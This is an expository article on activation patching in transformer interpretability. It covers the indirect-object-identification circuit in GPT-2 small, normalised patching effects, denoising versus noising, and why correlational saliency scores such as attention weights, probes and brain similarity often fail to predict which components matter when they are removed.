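# What a patching effect shows: telling causal importance from correlational saliency when ranking model components

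## What is activation patching, and how does it rank a model's components?

Activation patching is a technique for finding which parts of a neural network affect a particular output. A researcher runs the network on two inputs, copies one part's internal activity from one run into the other, and measures how much the output changes. The researcher repeats this for each part and ranks the parts by the size of the change. The technique belongs to mechanistic interpretability, a field that tries to explain a trained network's behaviour by its internal computation. Most of what researchers know about it comes from studying narrow tasks, such as choosing between two names, in language models that are small by present standards.

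Almost all of these models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a long vector of numbers for each token position, the residual stream. Every layer adds something to that vector, through two types of component. An attention head brings in information from earlier positions, and its attention weights set how much it takes from each. An MLP layer (short for multilayer perceptron) transforms the vector at one position without drawing on the others. Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, describe the step from one layer to the next with a simple sum:

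$$h_i^{(l-1)} + a_i^{(l)} + m_i^{(l)} = h_i^{(l)}$$

Here *h* with the superscript *l* is the residual stream at position *i* after layer *l*, *a* is what the layer's attention heads add, and *m* is what its MLP adds. After the last layer the model turns the vector at the final position into a raw score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The higher a token's logit, the more probable the model makes it as the next token.

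Each attention head adds its output to the residual stream, so a researcher can overwrite one head's output and let the rest of the computation run. GPT-2 small, the model on which most of this work started, has 12 layers of 12 heads, or 144 in all. Researchers label a head by its layer and its number within the layer, both counted from zero, so 9.6 is head 6 of layer 9.

### The three runs

The standard example comes from *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022). Its task, indirect object identification (IOI), uses sentences like "When John and Mary went to the shop, John gave a book to", which the model should continue with "Mary". The model is scored by its logit difference, here the logit for "Mary" minus the logit for "John". Across 100,000 such sentences, GPT-2 small had an average logit difference of 3.56 and gave the correct name the higher logit 99.3%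 of the time. A component that raises the logits of all names equally, because a name should come next, doesn't change the difference, so the measure isolates the choice between the two people.

Patching then takes three runs.

1. **Clean run.** The researcher runs the model on the clean prompt, the one that produces the behaviour, and stores the activations of its components.
2. **Corrupted run.** The researcher runs the model on a contrasting prompt that removes or reverses the behaviour. Changing the second "John" to "Mary" will do: "When John and Mary went to the shop, Mary gave a book to" calls for "John", so the logit difference, still Mary minus John, turns negative.
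3. **Patched run.** The researcher runs the corrupted prompt again, but overwrites the activation of one component with the value stored from the clean run. Everything later in the network computes as usual from the altered stream.

Because of that last point, the measured change includes every route from the patched component to the output, including routes through other heads.

Raw changes in logit difference are hard to compare between prompts, so Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, divide by the distance between the clean and corrupted results:

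$$\text{effect} = \frac{LD_{\text{patched}} - LD_{\text{corrupted}}}{LD_{\text{clean}} - LD_{\text{corrupted}}}$$

If the clean prompt gives a logit difference of 4, the corrupted prompt gives −2, and the corrupted prompt with one head patched gives 1, then the effect is (1 − (−2)) / (4 − (−2)) = 0.5. Patching in that head's clean activation moved the output halfway back to the clean result. An effect of 0 means the patch did not change the logit difference, and an effect of 1 means it restored the clean value. Most effects lie in between, but an effect is negative when the head's clean activation pushes the model further towards the wrong name.

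The copying can also run the other way. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, call the procedure above denoising, since it puts a clean activation into a corrupted run. Noising puts a corrupted activation into the clean run. Its effect is the drop in performance from clean to patched, divided by the drop from clean to corrupted. If noising the same head lowers the clean logit difference from 4 to 3, the noising effect is 1/6 (about 0.17). The same head can score 0.5 with denoising and 0.17 with noising because restoring a behaviour is a different test from breaking it.

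### From one effect to a ranking

To rank the heads, the researcher repeats the patched run for each of the 144 heads on many pairs of prompts and averages each head's effects. Suppose head A averages 0.5, head B 0.2 and head C −0.3, with the others close to zero. Head C ranks second by absolute size but last by signed value. The same measurements can therefore give different rankings, depending on whether the researcher is looking for heads with large effects in either direction or only for heads that help.

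Activation patching can take a lot of computing time. Each pair of prompts needs only one clean and one corrupted run, but each component needs its own patched run. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026), which applies patching to models that turn images and instructions into robot actions, names this as the method's downside. Measuring every layer and token position separately in a large model requires many runs.

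In *Representations in Motion*, Yang, Chan and colleagues (2026) followed the usual workflow on a somewhat larger language model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which has eight billion parameters. They looked for the heads that make the model misjudge true and false statements when its instructions tell it to lie. They started from runs under an honest prompt and replaced one head's activation at a time with that head's average activation under lying prompts. Most heads had little or no effect on the answer, but a handful in the middle layers had a large effect. They then ranked the heads and patched the top *k* together, for *k* from 1 to 30, and compared the results with patching the same number of randomly chosen heads. A few top heads recovered most of the change in behaviour, and the random heads produced almost none. The random heads are an important control because they test whether overwriting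 any set of heads of that size would have the same effect.

### The IOI circuit in GPT-2 small

Wang and colleagues wanted more than a ranking, so they worked backwards from the logits, looking first for heads that influence the logits directly, then for heads that influence those heads, and so on towards the input. They used path patching, a narrower form of activation patching that lets one head's changed activation reach only chosen later components and freezes the other heads at their original values. Their corrupted prompts used three unrelated names, so that no name occurred twice and the sentence no longer had a single right answer.

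They arrived at a circuit, a subset of components and connections that they propose as the mechanism for this one behaviour. The circuit has 26 heads in seven groups. In the table, "first John" and "second John" are the two mentions of the subject in the example sentence.

| Group | Heads | Job in "When John and Mary went to the shop, John gave a book to" |
|---|---|---|
| Previous token | 2.2, 4.11 | Copy information about the first John to the token after it |
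| Duplicate token | 0.1, 0.10, 3.0 | At the second John, attend to the first John and signal that the name has occurred before |
| Induction | 5.5, 5.8, 5.9, 6.9 | Produce the same signal by another route, from the token that the previous token heads have marked |
| S-inhibition | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | At the final "to", pick up the signal from the second John and steer the name movers away from John (S stands for subject) |
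| Name mover | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | At the final "to", attend to Mary and copy that name to the output |
| Negative name mover | 10.7, 11.10 | Attend to names as the name movers do, but lower the logit of the name they attend to |
| Backup name mover | 9.0, 9.7, 10.1, 10.2, 10.6, 10.10, 11.2, 11.9 | Do little of the copying normally, and take it over when a researcher removes the name movers |

Put together, the heads carry out a short procedure: find the names, discard the one that occurs twice, output the one that is left.

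The evidence for these jobs is uneven, but it is good for the name movers. On IOI sentences they give the right name an average attention weight of 0.59, and the more attention they give a name, the more strongly they write it. Wang and colleagues also simulated what each of these heads would write if it attended only to a single name. That name was among the top five tokens in the output in more than 95% of cases, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

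The S-inhibition heads could be passing on the repeated person's name ("John") or the position where that name first appeared in the sentence. To separate the two, Wang and colleagues patched in the heads' outputs from altered sentences in which only the name, only the position, or both were wrong. The logit difference, normally 3.55, fell to 1.77 with the wrong name, −0.99 with the wrong position and −3.16 with both wrong. A negative difference means the model favoured the wrong person. So the heads transmit both signals, and position has the larger effect.

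The account is less thorough for heads earlier in the circuit. Wang and colleagues write that they lacked time for some checks on the duplicate token and induction heads. Three heads in those groups (0.10, 5.8 and 5.9) have blurry attention patterns, and later studies often leave them out and count two heads in each group. The only explanation for the negative name movers is a guess that they hedge the model's predictions, which would limit the penalty in training when a prediction is wrong. The count of eight backup heads depends on a cut-off that Wang and colleagues call arbitrary.

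The circuit contains no MLP layers because the study set them aside, though they do affect the task. Knocking out the first MLP layer alone reverses the sign of the logit difference. That layer strongly affects GPT-2's output on any task, so it would be near the top of a ranking that combined heads and MLP layers, but its position would show nothing specific to the John and Mary task.

An ordinary sweep recovers only part of the table. Zhang and Nanda patched each head's output in turn on 500 IOI prompts, with the second "John" changed to "Mary" in the corrupted version. They counted a head as detected if its effect was at least two standard deviations from the average over heads. Scored by logit difference, the sweep found three of the four S-inhibition heads and both negative name movers, but only one of the three name movers, the heads that put the answer into the output. Every head it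 detected was in the published circuit. The top of this ranking was therefore a good place to start looking for the circuit's heads, but it missed too many important ones to serve as a list of them.

### Where the method comes from

Pearl (2001), in *Direct and Indirect Effects*, explained the logic behind patching with a medical example. A drug gives patients headaches, they take aspirin for the headaches, and the aspirin itself affects the disease. To isolate the part of the drug's effect that runs through the aspirin, Pearl imagined withholding the drug while giving each patient exactly as much aspirin as they would have taken with the drug. Any change in recovery is then due to the aspirin, which is called a mediator, and the size of the change is the natural indirect effect. A doctor can't run this experiment, because nobody can observe the same patient both treated and untreated.

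Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020) brought causal mediation analysis to language models in *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP*. They treated the input as the cause and a neuron or attention head as the mediator, and noted that a researcher can rerun a neural network on the same sentence under any intervention. They used the method to study gender bias. After "The nurse said that", GPT-2 gave "he" a probability of 3.1% and "she" 22.4%, a ratio of 0.14. Changing "nurse" to "man" raised the ratio to about 13. They then kept "nurse" in the sentence and set single neurons to the values they would have had with "man". In a companion experiment on attention, they used sentences where a pronoun could refer to either of two people. Intervening on ten of GPT-2 small's 144 heads was enough to match the effect of intervening on all of them.

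Two years later Meng and colleagues used the approach to study where a model stores facts. They gave GPT-2 XL, which has 1.5 billion parameters, prompts such as one about the Space Needle, which it completes with "Seattle". In a method they called causal tracing, they corrupted each prompt by adding random noise to the subject's name as it entered the network, then restored one internal state at a time. Over 1,000 facts, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring the residual stream at layer 15, at the last token of the subject's name, brought back 8.7 points, which would be 0.47 on the normalised scale. At that token, MLP layers had a much larger effect than attention, peaking at 6.6 points compared with 1.6.

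Causal tracing, interchange intervention and resample ablation are all names still used for nearly the same operation. By 2026 it had spread beyond text-only models. *Projective Steering of In Situ-Identified Attention Heads Improves Directional Relation Prediction* (2026), for example, patches heads one by one in models that take both images and text. Some studies also use stricter controls. In *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* (2026), a patch counts as evidence for a circuit only if it outperforms two others, one that patches the same heads from a prompt with the same rule but different tokens, and one that patches an equal number of random heads outside the circuit. The tasks and models studied have changed less. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (Méloux, Portet and Peyrard, 2026) examines how stable such results are using the IOI task and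 two others, on GPT-2 small and two versions of a one-billion-parameter Llama.

### Saliency, causal importance and mechanism

Before interventions became common, researchers studied language models mainly by correlation. A typical tool was the probe, a small classifier trained to predict some property, such as a word's grammatical role, from a layer's activity. Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues (2024) observe in *The Quest for the Right Mediator* that such studies often did not test their claims causally. A probe can succeed by using information that is present in the layer but that the model never uses.

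Correlational saliency is how strongly a component stands out on a score that involves no intervention. Examples are high probe accuracy, a large attention weight on an interesting word, and resemblance to a known type of head. Patching measures causal importance, which is how much the output depends on the component under a stated intervention. A mechanism is more than either, since it consists of the components, and the steps between them, by which the model produces the behaviour on ordinary inputs. Mueller and colleagues use the word as it is used in the study of causality, to mean a chain that leads from a cause to its effect.

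The backup name movers in GPT-2 small show that a head can be salient without having much causal importance. In the intact model, four of them (9.0, 10.1, 10.6 and 10.10) behave much like name movers, attending to the right name and writing it, so a ranking by attention to "Mary" would place them high. Yet their direct effect on the logit difference is small until the real name movers are knocked out, after which heads from this group become main contributors. Their weights are the same before and after the knockout, so how much these heads matter depends on the state of the rest of the network.

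Causal importance is easier to confuse with mechanism, because a patching effect really is causal. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) presents patching as a way to make definitive causal claims and says an effect near 1.0 identifies a sufficient causal mediator. That interpretation is fair for one component, one pair of prompts and one direction of patching, but it doesn't extend to the component in general. As Méloux and colleagues stress, the score depends on both the clean input and the source of the replacement activation, so it isn't a fixed property of a head.

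A patch can also have a sizeable effect without restoring anything the model does when it answers correctly. In the worked case, the logit difference is 4 on the clean prompt and −2 on the corrupted one. Suppose a patch only does damage, so that the model can no longer distinguish the two names and gives them equal logits. The logit difference is then 0 and the normalised effect is 2/6, or 0.33, which would rank high in most rankings even though the patch has restored nothing about Mary. Heimersheim and Nanda warn of this false positive and advise checking the two logits separately, which here would show that John's logit has fallen and Mary's has not risen.

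## Do the components that look important matter when they are removed?

Components that look important often matter much less than their scores suggest. Researchers commonly score components without intervening on the model, by looking at where a head puts its attention, how much a component adds directly to the output, what information a probe can decode from it, or how closely it resembles a template or a recording of human brain activity. To test such a score, they remove the highest-scoring components and check whether performance falls further than when they remove the same number at random. Removal, or ablation, usually means replacing a component's output with zeros or with its average over many prompts.

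### Attention weight

The attention weight is only half of what determines a head's output. At position *i* the head produces

$$o_i = \sum_j A_{ij} v_j$$

where *A* is the weight that position *i* gives to position *j*, and *v* is the value vector, the information the head would copy from there. If the value vector is close to zero, even a weight of 0.9 adds almost nothing to the residual stream. This happens in practice because a head's weights must add up to one, so a head with nothing useful to add still has to put its attention somewhere. In *A Unifying View of Attention Sinks* (2026), researchers trained a single head to output nothing for flagged tokens and to reproduce all the others. The head learned to direct the flagged tokens' attention to one token whose value vector had shrunk towards zero.

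Such a token is called an attention sink, and in language models it is often the first one in the text. *Garbage Attention in Large Language Models* (2026) removed heads one at a time from three models with four to eight billion parameters. Removing the heads that gave the most attention to the first token had consistently little effect on scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam.

Focused attention on something other than a sink doesn't guarantee that a head matters either. In *Where Computation Lives Inside TabPFN*, Gupta, Kumar and colleagues (2026) studied a transformer that predicts values in tables and has three heads per layer for exchanging information between columns. They scored how concentrated each head's attention was, with lower scores meaning more concentrated. On data following the rule *y = ab + c*, heads 0 and 2 both scored 0.22 in the first layer. Removing head 2 from that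 layer changed the prediction by 0.076 standard deviations, about five times the effect of removing any other head at any layer, while removing head 0 had almost no effect. Patching separated the heads less clearly, since each of the three restored about 0.2 standard deviations at the layer where its effect was largest. Both of the study's datasets were synthetic, and the scores don't show which columns a head attends to, so heads 0 and 2 may have been focusing on different columns.

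Attention can also mislead about which parts of the input matter. Konda (2026), in *Transformers Learn the Mestre-Nagao Heuristic*, trained small two-layer transformers to predict whether an elliptic curve (a kind of cubic equation) has rank 0 or 1, where rank is a measure of how many rational solutions the curve has. The input was the first 128 numbers of a sequence associated with the curve. Konda then patched one position of the sequence at a time in a representative model, averaging over 200 pairs of curves.

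| Position | Patching effect | Attention weight in one first-layer head |
|---|---|---|
| 31 | 0.034 (ranked first) | below 0.01 |
| 13 | 0.031 (ranked second) | 0.095 |
| 11 | below 0.01 (outside the top ten) | 0.101 |

The attention column covers a single head, so another head may attend to position 31. The attention weights still matched the patching results in the broad pattern. Across 50 trained models, 198 of the 200 first-layer heads attended more to prime positions than to composite ones, and seven of the top ten positions by patching were prime. The mathematical reason is that the values at the primes determine all the others.

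### Direct contribution to the output

Since components only add to the residual stream, a researcher can split the model's output into one term per component. Nadaf (2026), in *reward-lens*, did this for reward models, which score answers during the training of language models. The score is

$$r = b + w \cdot e + \sum_c w \cdot o_c$$

where *e* is the initial input vector, *o* is what component *c* added, and *w* and *b* are the weights and constant that turn the final vector into a single number. A component with a large term has contributed a lot to the score.

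On some tasks, direct contribution is a much better guide than attention to which heads matter when removed. *Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads* (2026) compares ways of finding the heads that fetch an answer from a long text when the question and the text use different words. With no heads removed, Qwen3-8B scored 0.401 on overlap with the reference answer. Removing the top five heads by direct contribution lowered this to 0.321, and removing the top 50 lowered it to zero. When heads were ranked by an attention score based on matching tokens, the result was 0.406 after removing the top five and 0.292 after removing the top 50. Removing the heads ranked highest by direct contribution also produced the steepest fall in the other five models.

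But the terms leave out everything a component does through other components. The S-inhibition heads in the IOI circuit act mainly through the name movers, so most of their effect appears in the name movers' terms. The terms can also overstate a component's importance. *An Adversarial Example for Direct Logit Attribution* (2023) describes a small model in which later components erase what an earlier one wrote. The earlier component and the components that erase its output have large terms of opposite sign. Removing the earlier component leaves nothing to erase, so the output may hardly change.

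In two reward models with eight billion parameters, Nadaf compared the direct contributions and noising effects of 64 components: the attention and MLP parts of each of 32 layers. The correlation between the two rankings averaged −0.256 in one model and −0.027 in the other, where 1 means the same order and −1 the reverse. In one example from the first model, the last three MLP layers had the largest direct contributions (5.60, 1.90 and 0.91) but patching effects close to zero, while the first MLP layer had by far the largest patching effect (30.31).

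This is weak evidence, because Nadaf used only one pair of answers for each of three qualities (helpfulness, correctness and safety) in each model, or six comparisons. The first layer's lead may also mean little, since early layers carry the words of the input and the two answers in a pair are different texts. Nadaf attributes the late layers' small effects to redundancy, with parallel routes compensating for the patch. Redundancy can't explain the small effect of the last MLP layer, because no component comes after it to compensate, so part of the gap may come from how the library takes the two measurements.

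### Decodable information

Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026), in *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, tested whether a model uses the information a probe can find, on a task where they knew what the model had to compute. They trained two-layer transformers with one head per layer on strings of nested brackets such as ([{}]), where closing a bracket correctly requires finding the most recent one still open. In the harder versions of the task, probes could predict nesting depth with a correlation of 0.67 between predicted and true depth, but removing the directions the depth probe used did not lower accuracy. Blocking the attention from a closing bracket to its matching opener lowered accuracy on distant pairs by 97 percentage points, compared with 1.4 points for blocking a random connection.

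Sharma and colleagues found in further experiments that the same directions help determine where the second layer attends, so it would be too strong to conclude that the model ignores depth. *Refit the Probe* (2026) also argues that deleting a probe's direction is a poor way to delete information, because a new probe may still find the same information elsewhere in the activations. The paper recommends training a second probe after the deletion to check.

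In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) studied a larger model, Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, and a probe that detects whether a statement is true. They instructed the model to answer deceptively and broke down its activations with a sparse autoencoder, which approximates each activation as a weighted sum of a small share of 16,384 fixed directions, called features. They ranked the features by how closely they aligned with the probe and, separately, by how sensitive the model's answer was to them. Only 12 features appeared in both top 100s. Removing 16 features that ranked high on both lists flipped the model's true-or-false answer for 13% of statements. Removing 16 that ranked high only for the probe flipped 6%, and removing 16 random ones flipped 1%. The features that ranked high only for the probe therefore had more effect than random ones, but less than half the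 effect of those that ranked high on both lists.

### Induction heads and few-shot learning

Induction heads, which look for an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy what came after it, are a harder case because they seemed to pass the removal test. For several years researchers considered them the main mechanism of few-shot learning, in which a model picks up a task from a few examples in its prompt, and removing them made models worse at it. But Yin and Steinhardt (2025) found in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* that most of this damage had another cause.

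They compared induction heads with function-vector heads, whose outputs carry a compact representation of the task. Adding those outputs to a model's activations can make it perform the task even when the prompt has no useful examples. They gave every head two scores in each of 12 models, from Pythia with 70 million parameters to Llama 2 with seven billion.

The induction score uses a sequence of 50 random tokens repeated once:

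$$S_I = \sum_{i=1}^{50} a_{r'_i \to r_{i+1}}$$

Here *a* is the attention from the second copy of token *i* to the token that followed its first copy. The score averages this over 1,000 sequences and scales it to between 0 and 1. It measures how closely the head's attention matches the induction template, without any intervention.

The function-vector score is a patching effect. Yin and Steinhardt shuffled the answers in the examples, so that the prompt no longer showed the task, and then set one head to its average activation on intact prompts:

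$$S_{FV} = f(\tilde{p} \mid a := \bar{a})[y] - f(\tilde{p})[y]$$

The score is the resulting gain in the probability *f* of the right answer *y* on the shuffled prompt.

The top 2% of heads by induction score and the top 2% by function-vector score had no overlap in seven of the 12 models, and overlapped by 5–15% in the rest. Yet the two scores were correlated. In most models, the top function-vector heads were at around the 90th to 95th percentile for induction, and the top induction heads ranked about as high for function vectors.

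Yin and Steinhardt then removed between 1% and 20% of the heads, replacing each output with its average, and tested the models on 19 tasks that they had not used for scoring. Removing heads by function-vector score reduced few-shot accuracy the most, but removing them by induction score also reduced it more than random removal did. They then removed the top induction heads again but kept any that were also in the top 2% by function-vector score. In models with more than one billion parameters, the drop in accuracy was close to that from random removal. Removing function-vector heads while keeping the top induction heads still caused a large drop.

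This is confounding, as when coffee drinkers have more lung cancer because more of them smoke. Comparing only non-smokers removes the apparent effect of coffee. Here the induction score predicted damage because some high-scoring heads also had high function-vector scores. When Yin and Steinhardt left those heads in place, the induction score lost most of its predictive power. The correlation may come from training. In the Pythia models, they found that many function-vector heads started out with high induction scores, which declined as their function-vector scores grew. They saw no head develop in the opposite direction.

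The comparison slightly favors the function-vector score as a predictor of few-shot damage, though, because the score is itself an effect on few-shot answers. The exclusion rule also can't determine which activity matters in a head that does both. The result depends on model size too. The two types of head had similar effects in the 70-million-parameter model, and the gap widened as models grew.

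Which type of head matters more also depends on what "in-context learning" means. Earlier work had often measured it by the token-loss difference, which is how much better a model predicts the 500th token of a text than the 50th. On that measure, the order reversed in models above 345 million parameters. Removing induction heads did more harm than removing function-vector heads, although the difference shrank with scale. *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (2026) reports the same split in three further models.

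Strengthening the template doesn't necessarily make a model depend on it more. Sabry and Belz (2025), in *Induction Signatures Are Not Enough*, added short copying exercises to the training text of models with up to one billion parameters. In the two smaller sizes, induction heads appeared in earlier layers. In the one-billion-parameter model, removing the top 2% of induction heads in each layer lowered few-shot scores by 14.5%, compared with 19.5% in a model trained on ordinary text. Removing random heads instead lowered scores by 2.6% and 4.0%, respectively. Sabry and Belz did not control for function-vector scores, so confounding could account for some of the extra damage from removing induction heads. Results for their smallest models were noisy enough that removing random heads from one improved its score by 17%.

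### Similarity to brain activity

When part of a model responds to a task the way a human brain does, researchers often take this as a sign that the two compute something similar. In *Which Attention Heads Are Like the Human Head?*, Pinier, Opiełka and colleagues (2026) tested whether attention heads that resemble the brain in this way matter to the model. People and models completed sequences with one of eight abstract patterns, such as AAABAAA, where the answer is B. For each of the 28 pairs of patterns, the researchers measured how much people's frontal brain signals differed as they looked at the sequences, and how much a head's outputs differed. The head's brain score is the correlation between these two sets of differences.

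Across 17 models with 3 to 72 billion parameters, brain scores were almost uncorrelated with patching effects, which were estimated from gradients for 16 of the models. The average rank correlation was 0.017, and the highest in any model was 0.077. Pinier and colleagues then ranked heads by each of several scores, removed them in that order by setting their outputs to zero, and compared the loss of accuracy with the loss from removing heads at random.

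| Heads removed in order of | Largest average loss beyond random removal | Share of heads removed at that point |
|---|---|---|
| Function-vector score (patching) | 42.6 points | 12.5% |
| Concept score (outputs group sequences by pattern, whatever the symbols) | 20.7 points | 19.5% |
| Brain score | 12.8 points | 24.5% |
| Attention to repeated symbols | 11.2 points | 15.5% |
| Attention to the odd symbol out | 0.3 points or less | at every share tested |

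Brain-like heads mattered somewhat, since removing them did more damage than removing random heads in 15 of the 17 models. But the worst loss was less than a third of the worst loss from removing function-vector heads, and reaching it took almost twice as many removals.

The most surprising result is in the last row of the table, for what Pinier and colleagues call novelty heads because they attend to the symbol that occurs only once, such as the B in AAABAAA. People look at that symbol too, and the heads' attention matched human gaze in all 17 models. The symbol is also the right answer in five of the eight patterns. Yet removing 800 of these heads from Llama-3.1-70B lowered its accuracy only from 71.5% to 63.5%, while removing 800 random heads typically took it below 50%. A random set will include some heads the task depends on, and the novelty ranking seems to put those near the bottom.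 Function-vector heads often attend to the same symbol, so you can't tell whether a head matters from where it attends.

Some caution is warranted because the brain score relies on one type of signal and 28 comparisons, and noise in it would push any correlation towards zero. The random sets also matched the number of heads removed but not their layers, which seem to matter. When Pinier and colleagues chose 130 novelty heads from roughly the same middle layers as 130 repetition heads, removing the novelty heads lowered performance by 15 points, compared with 5.5 for the repetition heads.

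Other work on brain-inspired scores gives mixed results. Pinier and colleagues cite *When Language Models Lose Their Mind* (2026) as showing that models perform worse after training that makes them less brain-like, but this training changes the whole model and doesn't rank its heads. Another approach uses localizers, a method from neuroscience that selects units that respond more to one kind of material than another. One group found that units selected with a language localizer predicted brain data better than random units and that zeroing them harmed the model. *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?* (2025) objects that zeroing can do damage unrelated to what the units normally do. Jamaa, AlKhamissi and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Contrast Localizer for Identifying Causal Units in Social & Mathematical Tasks*, found in tests on 16 models that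 removing weakly responding units sometimes hurt performance more than removing strongly responding ones. Units chosen for mathematics often mattered more for reasoning about other people's beliefs than units chosen for that reasoning.

### When saliency agrees with removal

Scores without intervention are still worth computing, partly because they take much less time than patching. On a single graphics processor, Nadaf's library took about ten seconds to calculate the direct contributions for one pair of answers and about 30 minutes to patch the 64 components.

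These scores can also correctly identify important components, especially when they measure something the task clearly requires. In *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025), models predicted synthetic token sequences from patterns earlier in the prompt, a task well suited to induction heads. Removing all the induction heads reduced models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters to guessing, while removing the same number of other heads did little. *Mechanistic Attention Guidance for Agent Memory Refinement* (2026) reports a similar result for AI agents that consult records of past tasks. Blocking the five or ten heads with the highest retrieval scores removed much of the benefit of having the records, while blocking random heads had little effect.

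A score that takes little compute can therefore produce a shortlist for patching, but patching only the shortlist will miss any important component that isn't on it. If Konda had patched only the positions that received a lot of attention, position 31 would probably have gone untested.

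## What does a large patching effect show about what a component does?

A large patching effect shows that the output depends on a component's activation, but the component may not compute the answer itself. Suppose that patching one attention head on the IOI task restores most of the logit difference between "Mary" and "John". The head could be passing on a result from an earlier layer, putting information where another component can use it, or supplying something the model needs for every task.

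### Same effect, different jobs

Heimersheim and Nanda illustrate the problem with an invented circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head in the first layer copies information about "Nobel" to the position of "Peace". In the next layer, a neuron (a single unit of an MLP layer) responds to the two words together and raises the logit for "Prize". When the corrupted prompts are random English words, noising either the head or the neuron breaks the completion, so the two tie at the top of a ranking. But only the neuron combines the two words, using the information that the head copied.

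If we add a third component that only passes the neuron's output to the final layer, denoising it would restore "Prize" completely, although it plays no part in computing the answer. Its clean activation already contains the result, because everything before it also ran on the clean prompt. In real models, denoising a late component can likewise have a large effect because of computation done earlier. For example, the name movers in the IOI circuit write the answer, but earlier heads have already determined which name to avoid.

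A component can also matter to a task without doing anything specific to that task. Cutting the power to a calculator stops it from adding, but the power supply doesn't do arithmetic. GPT-2's first MLP layer may be an example, since it matters a great deal on IOI sentences but also on every other task.

Patching from a closely matched prompt avoids part of this problem, because swapping whatever part of a component's output is the same on both prompts changes nothing. But an early layer that processes individual words will have different activations wherever the prompts' words differ, whatever the task.

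Path patching can separate some of these roles. Suppose components A and B both have large effects, and B reads from A. A might act only through B, or it might write to the output directly while B just strengthens or weakens the signal. Heimersheim and Nanda point out that ordinary patching gives the same results in both cases. Patching only the direct path from A to the output has an effect only in the second case.

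### A perfect score that locates nothing

An effect of 1 may carry no information about location at all. The layers after layer *l* receive information about the prompt only through the residual stream, so the logit difference is a function of the stream's vectors at the *n* token positions:

$$LD = F_l\left(h_1^{(l)}, \dots, h_n^{(l)}\right)$$

If a researcher runs the corrupted prompt and replaces all *n* vectors with their clean values, the rest of the network receives exactly what it received in the clean run. The patched logit difference then equals the clean one:

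$$\text{effect} = \frac{LD_{\text{clean}} - LD_{\text{corrupted}}}{LD_{\text{clean}} - LD_{\text{corrupted}}} = 1$$

This holds at every layer, so a sweep over layers would produce a flat line at 1. It also holds on every task, and would hold even in a network with random weights, as long as the two prompts gave different outputs.

Patching starts to locate information when it replaces only part of the residual stream. Restoring a single token position at one layer shows how much of the relevant information has reached that position by that layer. In Meng and colleagues' causal tracing experiment, for example, much of the information the model needed had reached the last token of the subject's name by layer 15. But the vector there is the sum of everything added by the layers up to that point, so the result doesn't show which of them produced the information.

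### Necessity and sufficiency

The meaning of a large effect also depends on the direction of patching. Suppose two components, A and B, feed a third, and both are on in the clean run and off in the corrupted run. In an OR circuit, the output is on if either A or B is on, while an AND circuit requires both. The table shows the effect of patching A alone.

| Circuit | Denoising A (A on, B off) | Noising A (A off, B on) |
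|---|---|---|
| OR | Output on, effect 1 | Output on, effect 0 |
| AND | Output off, effect 0 | Output off, effect 1 |

Component A is equally involved in all four cells, but two of the experiments would put it at the top of a ranking and two at the bottom.

A large denoising effect means that restoring the clean activation was sufficient to bring the behaviour back, while a large noising effect means that the clean activation was necessary to keep it. Neither result implies the other. A small effect is weak evidence that a component is uninvolved, since denoising misses both inputs of an AND circuit and noising misses both inputs of an OR circuit.

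Both structures occur in transformers. An AND arises when a later component depends on both an earlier component's output and something else. In the "Nobel Peace" circuit, denoising the head alone has no effect because the input still has a random word in place of "Peace". Backup heads behave like an OR, though usually an incomplete one, because they compensate for only part of the lost effect. Most real effects fall between a pure AND and a pure OR. A head that scores 0.5 with denoising and 0.17 with noising, as in the example that introduced the two directions, is closer to an OR.

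The patch is "sufficient" only in combination with the corrupted run. It supplies only what differs between the two prompts, because the corrupted run already contains everything they share, such as the grammar of the sentence and the prediction that a name comes next.

A set of components that restores the behaviour may not be the whole circuit. In the invented example, denoising two connections is enough to restore "Prize": the one that brings "Nobel" to the head and the one that brings "Peace" to the neuron. The head then passes on the right information without further patching. To test whether a proposed circuit is complete, a researcher instead noises everything outside it. The behaviour then survives only if three connections stay clean, including the one from the head to the neuron. Heimersheim and Nanda therefore describe what denoising finds as a cross-section of the circuit.

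### Causes and mechanisms

Philosophers of science draw a related distinction between finding a cause and explaining a mechanism. Millière and Buckner (2024) apply it to neural networks in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*. They start from interventionism, an account of causation associated with James Woodward. On this account, X is a direct cause of Y if some possible intervention on X would change Y or its probability while everything else stays fixed.

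By this standard, a component with a real patching effect is a cause of the output, whether it computes the answer, relays it or merely keeps the network working. It may not be a direct cause, because ordinary patching measures its influence along every path to the output. Path patching comes closer to identifying direct causes.

A mechanistic explanation, as Millière and Buckner describe it, identifies the parts of a system, what each part does, and how their organisation produces the behaviour. Removing gears from a clock one at a time would show which ones it needs to run, but not how they turn the unwinding of a spring into a steady tick. Similarly, a ranking by patching effect lists parts that matter, but not what those parts do or how they work together. Finding that out takes other experiments, like those that showed what signals the S-inhibition heads send.

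Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, make the same point about whole explanations. They say an explanation has behavioural faithfulness if it gives the same outputs as the model, and explanatory faithfulness if its intermediate steps also match the model's activations, layer by layer. Two programs can sort every list correctly by different methods, so comparing their outputs can't show that they work the same way.

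### Does localisation tell you where to edit?

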